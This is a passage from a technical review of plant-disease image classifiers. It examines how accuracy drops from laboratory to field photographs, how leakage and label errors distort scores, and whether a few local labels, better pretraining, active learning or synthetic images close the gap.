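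A mixed-to-test score measures how hard the images are for one model with one amount of training data. For the last score, the network received images shrunk to 100 × 100 pixels and had only about 2,100 PlantDoc photographs to train on. The score therefore does not prove that 70% of the photographs are too hard to diagnose, and a better model could change how much of the fall is attributed to the shift and how much to the difficulty of the images.

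### Near-copies in the test set

Data leakage inflates the starting score. Xu and colleagues warn that a random split can put nearly identical photographs of one symptom in both the training and test sets. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) reports 99.87% validation accuracy for a classifier that separates healthy from diseased PlantVillage leaves, and acknowledges that its random split may have this problem. The 99.35% from 2016 is less likely to be inflated this way, because Mohanty and colleagues kept photographs of the same leaf in the same set where they could.

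If a share L of the test images have near-copies in training, the copies can raise accuracy by at most

L × (1 − a)

where a is the accuracy the model would have had on those images without the copies. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *CropCop*, audited a pooled collection of 117,546 plant images and found 3,233 duplicate pairs that crossed its existing training, validation and test sets. Even if each pair involved a different test image, that would be under 7% of the test set. With a at 90%, the inflation would be less than one point.

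Ahmed and Abbas removed the duplicates they found, made a new split and still reached 98.51% accuracy, so such a high score does not require duplicates. But the new test set shares sources with the training set. Features of an image's border and framing alone were enough to predict the correct one of 120 classes for 23.74% of images.

Leakage can inflate test scores much more when many images come from the same subject. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022) tested this on optical coherence tomography scans, which are cross-sectional images of tissue. Splitting them into training and test sets by image, instead of by patient or scan volume, raised the Matthews correlation by 0.07 to 0.43, depending on the dataset.

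Kang (2026), in *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session*, tested several splits on 40,000 photographs of subtropical crops from Korean farms. An image classifier's macro-F1 was 0.823 with a random split, 0.762 with whole dates held out and 0.323 with whole farms held out. The dates all fell between August and November 2023, so holding out dates did not test the classifier on a new season.

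Leakage explains only part of the fall on the held-out farms. Some of the fall is real distribution shift, and only 35.1% of the images from those farms showed a combination of crop, plant part and disease that also occurred in training. Leakage differs from real shift because a near-copy of a training leaf inflates the score without representing anything a user would send.

Kang also re-examined a 2024 study by Lee, Park and colleagues that combined photographs with greenhouse sensor readings, and found that 31.5% of its test images were also in its training set. A classifier given only the date and time of each photograph reached a macro-F1 of 0.910 on that test, compared with the published 0.904 for the full model. Images that shared the same sensor readings nearly always came from the same day and showed the same disease, so a photograph's date and time were often enough to predict its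 label.

### Wrong labels, missing classes and unclear symptoms

PlantDoc's labels are less certain than those of deliberately infected plants. Singh and colleagues downloaded about 20,900 images from search engines and kept 2,598. Four people chose them using the text on the source websites and published disease guides, and two people checked each image. The researchers acknowledge that they lacked extensive expertise, so some labels may be wrong. They add that bacterial spot and Septoria leaf spot on tomato are hard to tell apart by eye.

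If a share e of the test labels are wrong, a model whose true accuracy is a will score about

a × (1 − e)

provided that label errors are equally common among easy and hard images and the model's own mistakes do not happen to match them. With a tenth of the labels wrong, a model with 95% true accuracy would score 85.5%, and one with 35% would score 31.5%. Label errors therefore take more points from good models than from poor ones. To explain the whole 2016 fall, more than two thirds of the outside photographs would need wrong labels, which is implausible for images that the researchers had checked by eye.

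The formula fails if people make the same error in the training and test sets, because the model can learn to repeat the error and score well. Such errors are also hard to find automatically. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of scanned documents, explains that common tools judge each label by the predictions of a model trained on the same labels. This method works only when most of those labels are right.

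Published error rates give only a rough idea of how common label errors are. *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026) reports errors in its own annotations for 2.5% of the items it drew from PlantDoc, but this figure does not measure how many of PlantDoc's disease labels are wrong. *WeedNet* (2025) checked plant photographs from iNaturalist, where volunteers identify species, and found about 4% mislabelled. Different names for the same disease can also make a right answer look wrong, so for *SAGE*, experts merged such names before building the test.

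Missing classes are easier to deal with. About 20 of AgriPath's 65 classes had no laboratory photographs, for example, but a study can score the other classes separately. *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* (Ye, Zhou and Zou, 2026) limited its PlantDoc test to the 21 classes shared with PlantVillage and removed images that appeared under more than one class. Its model scored 93.16% on PlantVillage and 56.96% on PlantDoc. The 36-point gap still doesn't measure the shift alone, because the PlantVillage score covers all 38 of that dataset's classes and the model used a different final classifier for each test.

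Some collections leave out unclear cases. *AgroVisNet* removed images on which its agronomists disagreed, and *PlantSeg* (2024), a collection of web photographs with outlined disease areas, discarded ambiguous ones. Farmers will still send such images. If a study compares a filtered collection with an unfiltered one, part of the fall comes from the filtering.

Testing experts on the photographs alone can help estimate how much of the remaining error is due to missing information. The three experts averaged 85.9% on wheat images, which suggests that even a very good model might not reach 100%. But their score is not a strict upper limit. *Classification of wheat diseases using deep learning networks* reports that its model beat the best pathologist by 2% on a subset of the images, though the model may have used the setting as a shortcut, since many of the mildew photographs came from a glasshouse.

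A fair test of experts needs a reference that does not depend on the photograph. *Overview of ExpertLifeCLEF 2018* (2025) describes a species test using plants that other experts had already identified in the field. The same approach could work for diseases, although field diagnoses can also be wrong. *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* compared a cassava app with experts' field diagnoses. The study deliberately chose plants with unclear symptoms for a third of the affected sample, so disagreements could reflect errors by either the app or the experts.

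### An invented example

Suppose a classifier trained on laboratory images scores 98% on a random split but 42% on 1,000 field photographs. All numbers in this example are invented. The team runs four more tests to estimate how much each cause contributes to the 56-point fall.

| Test | Accuracy | Points lost | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory images, random split | 98% | – | – |
| Laboratory images, photographs of each plant kept together | 92% | 6 | Near-copies |
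| Field images of known diseases, with other field images added to training | 81% | 11 | Harder images |
| Same field images, laboratory training only | 60% | 21 | Shift in the images |
| Same images and model, original labels | 56% | 4 | Wrong labels |
| All 1,000 field images | 42% | 14 | Missing classes |

Of the 1,000 field photographs, 250 show diseases that the model has no class for. Experts examine the plants in the other 750 and correct 50 labels. The laboratory-trained model classifies 450 of the 750 correctly, but 30 of those answers are wrong according to the original labels. That leaves 420 answers scored as correct, which is 56% of 750 and 42% of 1,000.

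The shift in the images accounts for 21 points, just over a third of the fall. Training on field photographs could recover those points on farms like the ones where the photographs were taken. Addressing the 14 points lost to missing classes requires examples of the new diseases, or a system that abstains when shown one. Users never had the benefit of the first 6 points, because those came from copies in the test set.

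If pathologists who see only the 750 photographs score 90%, a better model might improve on the 81% by 9 points. Exceeding 90% would probably require clearer photographs or examining the plant.

The share of the fall attributed to each cause depends partly on the order of the tests. If the team added the missing classes before restoring the wrong labels, accuracy would fall from 60% to 45% and then to 42%, so missing classes would account for 15 points and wrong labels for 3.

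### What a study should report

At a minimum, a study that claims to measure a fall from distribution shift should report:

- **Two scores on the same target images**, one from a model trained without target images and one from a model trained with some. The two training sets should be the same size.
- **The starting score under a grouped split**, with all photographs of a leaf or plant on one side. If the product is meant for new farms or seasons, the study should also hold out whole farms or seasons.
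- **The score on known classes alone**, along with the number of test images from classes that had no training examples.
- **How people assigned the labels**, including whether they examined the plant or only a photograph, and how many unclear images they removed. At least two experts should label a sample independently, so that readers can see how often they disagree.
- **The exact test set and its size.** The version of PlantDoc in *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) has 2,922 images instead of the original 2,598, and only 252 are for testing. At 50% accuracy, sampling error alone is about 6 points in either direction.

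## Whether anything replaces labelled images from the place of use

Better training methods, larger pretrained models and unlabelled photographs could each spare a developer from labelling images at every new farm, if they help as much as a few local labels would. In AgriPath, adding field photographs to the training set helped more than any change of model, but the study used far more labelled images than one farm could supply. Other studies have tried ten or even three images per disease.

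### Ten labelled images per disease

Nogami and colleagues used 223,073 photographs of cucumber, tomato and eggplant leaves from 23 fields. They trained on some fields and tested on others, except for a few diseases where they could separate the training and test images only by season. They set aside ten labelled target images of each disease, and ten of healthy leaves, for training.

Their method, TMPS, adds a second loss to the usual classification loss. For each training image x, the program draws one comparison image xᵢ from every class and turns the distances between their features into probabilities:

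P_i = exp(−‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖f(x) − f(xⱼ)‖²)

The added loss is −log P_y, where y is the correct class. It is small when the features of x are close to those of the comparison image from its own class and far from those of the others. Each comparison image comes from the target fields with probability p and from the source fields otherwise. If the program drew comparison images at random from the whole training set, less than 2% would be target images, because the set contains far more source images. Scores peaked at p = 0.7 on all three crops. Nogami and colleagues appear to have compared values of p on the test images, which would slightly inflate the method's scores.

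The table gives the average F1 over classes, in percent. Every row except the first used the same labelled target images.

| Training | Cucumber | Tomato | Eggplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source images only | 47.7 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| Distance loss, comparisons drawn at random | 49.1 | 69.3 | 71.0 |
| Source and target images pooled | 64.9 | 72.1 | 81.9 |
| Final layer fine-tuned on target images | 68.4 | 77.1 | 84.5 |
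| TMPS | 77.2 | 78.3 | 85.2 |

On every crop, fine-tuning, a standard technique, achieved most of TMPS's improvement using the same labels. On cucumber, TMPS gained 29.5 points over training without target images, while fine-tuning gained 20.7, so the new method added 8.8. On tomato, fine-tuning gained 15.6 points and TMPS added another 1.2, and on eggplant the gains were 9.0 and 0.7. The new method's contribution is larger when measured against pooled training, which TMPS beat by 12.3 points on cucumber.

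Cucumber has 11 classes, so labelling ten images per class added 110 images, about 0.1% of the 97,900 in the source set. They helped because of where they came from, since so few images could hardly have helped through quantity.

Fine-tuning raised F1 for some diseases from near zero to a usable level, for example from 1.7 to 77.0 for bacterial spot on cucumber. Such a jump may come from the model learning what the fields look like, because the labelled images and the test images come from the same fields. If all the target photographs of bacterial spot came from one field, ten of them would be enough to teach a model that field's appearance. Nogami and colleagues don't report how many target fields each disease came from, so the size of this effect is unknown.

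### Three labels, or none

Kudo and colleagues earlier tested fewer labelled target images on nearly the same photographs. They also gave DANN, the adversarial adaptation method, all of the target images without labels. Their own method, like TMPS, pulls source and target images of the same disease together.

| Training | Target labels per class | Cucumber | Eggplant | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
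| Source images only | 0 | 48.0 | 72.7 | 48.0 |
| DANN | 0 | 47.9 | 67.9 | 44.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 | 69.7 | 78.8 | 62.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 70.1 | 78.4 | 73.7 |
| Their method | 10 | 77.3 | 83.8 | 74.4 |

On cucumber, 33 labels raised macro-F1 by almost 22 points, while using DANN with about 18,000 unlabelled photographs did not improve it. DANN is only one way to use unlabelled images. Another method, MSUN, gained far more when it adapted from laboratory photographs, but nobody has compared it with a three-label baseline on the same fields.

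Increasing the number of labels from three to ten barely changed the fine-tuned score on cucumber and eggplant, probably because the network overfitted during a fixed 1,000 rounds of training. At its best point in training, fine-tuning with ten labels scored 76.3 on cucumber, close to the special method's score after the full run. Kudo and colleagues used the test labels to find that point, so a developer could not rely on finding it. Still, the result suggests that much of the special method's advantage on cucumber comes from protection against overfitting, which a few labelled validation images might also provide.

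### The peach orchard

*Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification* examines the same question with much less data. The researchers cropped 1,366 leaves from public photographs, sorted them into six classes such as bacterial spot and mite damage, and trained 14 networks. They then collected 180 leaf images in a commercial orchard in Murcia, Spain. Twelve of the 14 networks did worse on the orchard images, and the average macro-F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.58. The network that scored best on the public images fell from 0.849 to 0.548.

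They used four fifths of the orchard images for fine-tuning and the rest for testing. Retraining only the classification head, which turns a network's features into an answer, gave an average macro-F1 of 0.41, worse than no adaptation. Fine-tuning the last layers of each network gave 0.67. Retraining the whole network gave 0.72, recovering about two thirds of the lost performance. Choosing the best of three strategies for each network gave 0.78, recovering almost all of it, but that choice relies on the test scores.

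The accuracies in the paper are all multiples of 1/37, so the test set probably had 37 images. The network that did best after fine-tuning improved from 30 correct answers to 35. The 95% intervals for its accuracy are roughly 66% to 90% before fine-tuning and 82% to 99% after. Even if none of the earlier correct answers became wrong, a change of five images is just short of conventional statistical significance. *EfficientNet-CBAM-prototype* reports a similar interval for tomato, 61% to 88%, from 27 correct answers on 35 field images, where calling every leaf diseased would have given 25 correct answers.

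Macro-F1 is even less stable here. The orchard set has only seven leaves with damage from chewing insects, so one or two would be in the test set. Before fine-tuning, two of the networks each labelled 30 of the 37 images correctly, yet one had a macro-F1 of 0.81 and the other 0.56. With four classes, macro-F1 drops by the same 0.25 when the F1 for one class falls from 1 to 0.

A network fine-tuned on the orchard images could also learn to classify leaves by differences between the 2024 and 2025 photographs instead of by damage. Of the 107 healthy leaves, 73 came from 26 photographs taken in 2024 for another project, while every damaged leaf came from a 2025 campaign with a new camera module. If the leaves were split individually at random, leaves from the same photograph could also be in both the training and test sets.

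The 180 images support the claims that models trained on public photographs did poorly in this orchard and that local images helped there, but they are too few to rank 14 networks. Comparing the public and orchard scores also doesn't isolate the effect of distribution shift, because the public score covers six classes and the orchard score only four.

### What 110 labels cost

If an expert's opinion costs €5, labelling 110 cucumber images for one field costs €550. Doing this for 1,000 fields would require 110,000 labels, more than the number of cucumber images in the whole source set. Using three images per class would reduce the total to 33,000 labels.

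Finding the images may take more work than labelling them. Nogami and colleagues drew ten examples of each disease from photographs that experts had already labelled. Only 77 of their 17,991 cucumber test images show anthracnose, so someone labelling a similar collection in random order would need to label about 2,300 images to find ten anthracnose leaves. Many fields will also have only two or three of the ten diseases in a given season, so the full set of 110 images can't be collected there that season.

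Testing also requires labelled images. Measuring an accuracy of 85% to within 5 points takes about 200 independent ones, nearly twice the number allotted for training. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of how ecologists choose images to label, found that studies almost never count the labels used for validation.

A developer could spread these costs if labels from one field also worked on neighbouring fields or in the following year. Neither crop study tested this on another field. The closest evidence comes from weed mapping. For *BAWSeg*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) photographed two barley fields in Western Australia by drone between 2020 and 2023 and trained a network to mark crop, weeds and everything else. They scored it by intersection over union, the area that prediction and truth share divided by the area that either covers. The average was 75.6%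 on held-out parts of the same field, 71.2% on the other field and 69.2% in a different year. Most of the performance carried over, but the flights used one camera model, a fixed height and calibrated light, which removes much of the variation that affects phone pictures.

Satellite maps can be more stable still. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) reports that when a cropland model for Maine was fitted on one year between 2018 and 2023 and applied to another, its performance usually fell by only a fraction of a percentage point. However, telling cropland from forest using a whole year of satellite passes is much easier than diagnosing a lesion. *Dynamic-budget superpixel active learning for semantic segmentation* reports that models for ground-level crop and weed images often fail on other fields, and that teams often have to repeat the collection, labelling and training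 for each one.

### Choosing which images to label

Active learning is meant to get more from a fixed labelling budget. The model scores the unlabelled images, people label those that look most useful, and the model retrains before the next round. One common rule is to pick the images whose predictions have the highest entropy. Core-set selection instead picks images that together represent the whole collection.

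Choosing which images to label by the model's uncertainty can give large gains over choosing them at random. In *Active learning for data-efficient segmentation of tea buds and leaves*, for photographs taken from directly above, uncertainty-based selection gave a mean average precision of 0.785, compared with 0.670 for random selection with the same number of labels. For oblique photographs the scores were 0.697 and 0.550. Selecting images by plain entropy did nearly as well as using the paper's own selection rule.

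Other comparisons found no gain, or a loss. *Does It Depend on the Split?* (2026), which mapped tree species, chose 50 image patches per class to lie as far apart as possible and scored 0.344, compared with 0.406 for random patches. The paper attributes the lower score to isolated patches, which often show unusual stands of trees. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* cites studies in which uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection over much of the learning curve.

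A new farm is hard for this approach because the model's uncertainty is least reliable there. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) found that entropy and core-set selection usually matched or beat random selection, even when defects were rare, but lost efficiency under strong label shift. *How Many Labels Are Enough?* (Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) shows on medical images that a poorly chosen selection rule can raise labelling costs, and that a pilot using 15% to 30% of the budget can identify the best rule. With a budget of 110 labels, the pilot would have only 17 to 33 images, or two or three per class.

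Active learning may be most useful for finding rare diseases, where labelling randomly chosen images wastes nearly all of the effort on healthy leaves. But the team still needs a separate random sample to measure accuracy, because actively chosen images are not representative.

### Better models with the same labels

Das, Afreen and colleagues (2026), in *A100*, directly compare better pretraining with more labels. They pretrained a network on 3 million unlabelled farm images and compared it with the same network pretrained on general photographs. The task was to recognize 44 conditions of five crops.

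| Labelled training images | General pretraining | Farm pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 418, about 9.5 per class | 83.9% | 86.1% |
| About 4,200 | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| 41,595 | 99.0% | 99.0% |

With the fewest labels, farm pretraining added 2.2 points, while using ten times as many labels added 10.9. The split was random, so all the labelled images came from the same collections as the test images. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much either would help on unseen farms.

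The performance of vision-language models depends more on how the developer uses the labels. Ye and colleagues adapted CLIP to field photographs of cassava, with 16 labelled images for each of five classes. Without labels, the larger of two CLIP models had a macro-F1 of 22.1%. With the 80 labelled images, ten adaptation methods scored between 47.9% and 74.8%. Their own method scored highest. It adds written descriptions of symptoms and compares parts of the leaf with them, and it scored 70.6% on the smaller model. The choice of method therefore mattered much more than model size, but even the worst method raised the score by almost 26 points.

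Labelled images from elsewhere also helped, but less. With 16 PlantVillage images per class, the same method scored 57% on PlantDoc, compared with 45.4% for CLIP without labels. On the eight tomato classes, it scored 40.7%. *A Vision-Language Foundation Model for Leaf Disease Identification* (2025) reports accuracy almost always above 90% on unfamiliar datasets for a model pretrained on captioned leaf images. However, the model had been fine-tuned or given 16 labelled images per class from those datasets.

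A much stronger general model could still one day diagnose field photographs without local labels. The models researchers have tested on farmers' photographs so far fall far short of this, and nobody has yet compared the best models of late 2026 with ten-label fine-tuning on the same fields.

### Synthetic images

A developer can also use a few real photographs to generate more. *Generative diffusion models for agricultural AI* (2025) reports that adding generated images raised accuracy from 0.779 to 0.843 on tomato and from 0.602 to 0.765 on cassava. Gains levelled off as the share of generated images grew. A generator trained on a few photographs from one farm can vary the leaf's position and lighting, but those photographs contain little information about how the disease looks on another variety.

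In *Improving watermelon (Citrullus lanatus) disease classification*, Rai, Boyd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an image generator on 30 to 35 real photographs of each condition. A classifier trained only on real images had a weighted F1 of 0.65, while those trained on mixtures with ten synthetic images for each real one reached 1.00. The 0.65 is oddly low for three classes with more than 500 training images each, so part of the gain may reflect poor training of the real-only classifier. Rai and colleagues conclude that synthetic images alone cannot replace real ones.

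*Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) also found that real plant images generally worked better than synthetic ones as examples in a vision-language model's prompt when the test images were real.

### A disease that has not arrived

A developer cannot collect local labelled images of a disease that does not occur in the region. Photographs from regions where it does occur can be used instead, but the model can then learn to identify the disease by the foreign setting rather than by its symptoms.

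Local fine-tuning can also make a network forget diseases that are missing from the local images. Bacterial spot and mites never appeared in the peach orchard, so the researchers fine-tuned on the other four classes. That training did not reward the network for continuing to recognize bacterial spot, and the orchard test could not show whether it still did. Keeping source images of the absent diseases in the training set reduces the forgetting. But if those images all come from another region, the network may learn to identify diseases by where the photo was taken. Adding images of the local diseases from that region would weaken this shortcut.

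The case for synthetic images is strongest when there are no local photographs of a disease. *VitiForge* (Leite, Fontoura and colleagues, 2025) drew grape diseases with rules instead of learning them from photographs. For black rot, the program places spots with a pale yellow halo, a dark brown border and a grey centre on a three-dimensional leaf, then varies the light and background. These images could train a classifier without any real diseased leaves, and they helped most when real images were few. Once there were enough real images, a learned generator did better. A pathologist could write such rules from a textbook description, though the disease may look different on a local variety. The app should still send unfamiliar leaves to an expert, and the cases the expert confirms would provide the first local labels.

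### An experiment that would decide the matter

Existing studies change the labels, the fields and the model together, or test on the fields that supplied the labels. A decisive experiment would take one large source collection and about 20 unseen farms, each with several diseases and two seasons of expert-labelled photographs. At each farm it would compare:

- no local data, with the best available pretrained model
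- all the unlabelled images, with the best adaptation method
- three and ten local labels per class, with ordinary fine-tuning and with TMPS
- the same budgets spent by active learning, counting every label, including those for validation
- the same number of new labels from other farms

The last condition separates the value of local labels from the value of new labels in general. The researchers would choose all settings beforehand using other farms, then test every model on the same images from each farm. These images would come from held-out plots in the first season and from the whole farm in the second. The researchers would also test each model on a neighbouring farm, and repeat the training without the local labels for one disease to simulate the arrival of a new one.

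The unit of analysis should be the farm rather than the photograph. If the difference between two methods varied between farms with a standard deviation of 8 points, a study of 20 farms would estimate the average difference to within about 4 points. Most developers could stop labelling training images at each farm, and label only enough to check accuracy, if a method without local labels came within about 4 points of fine-tuning with ten labels per class, both in each of the two seasons and for rare diseases.
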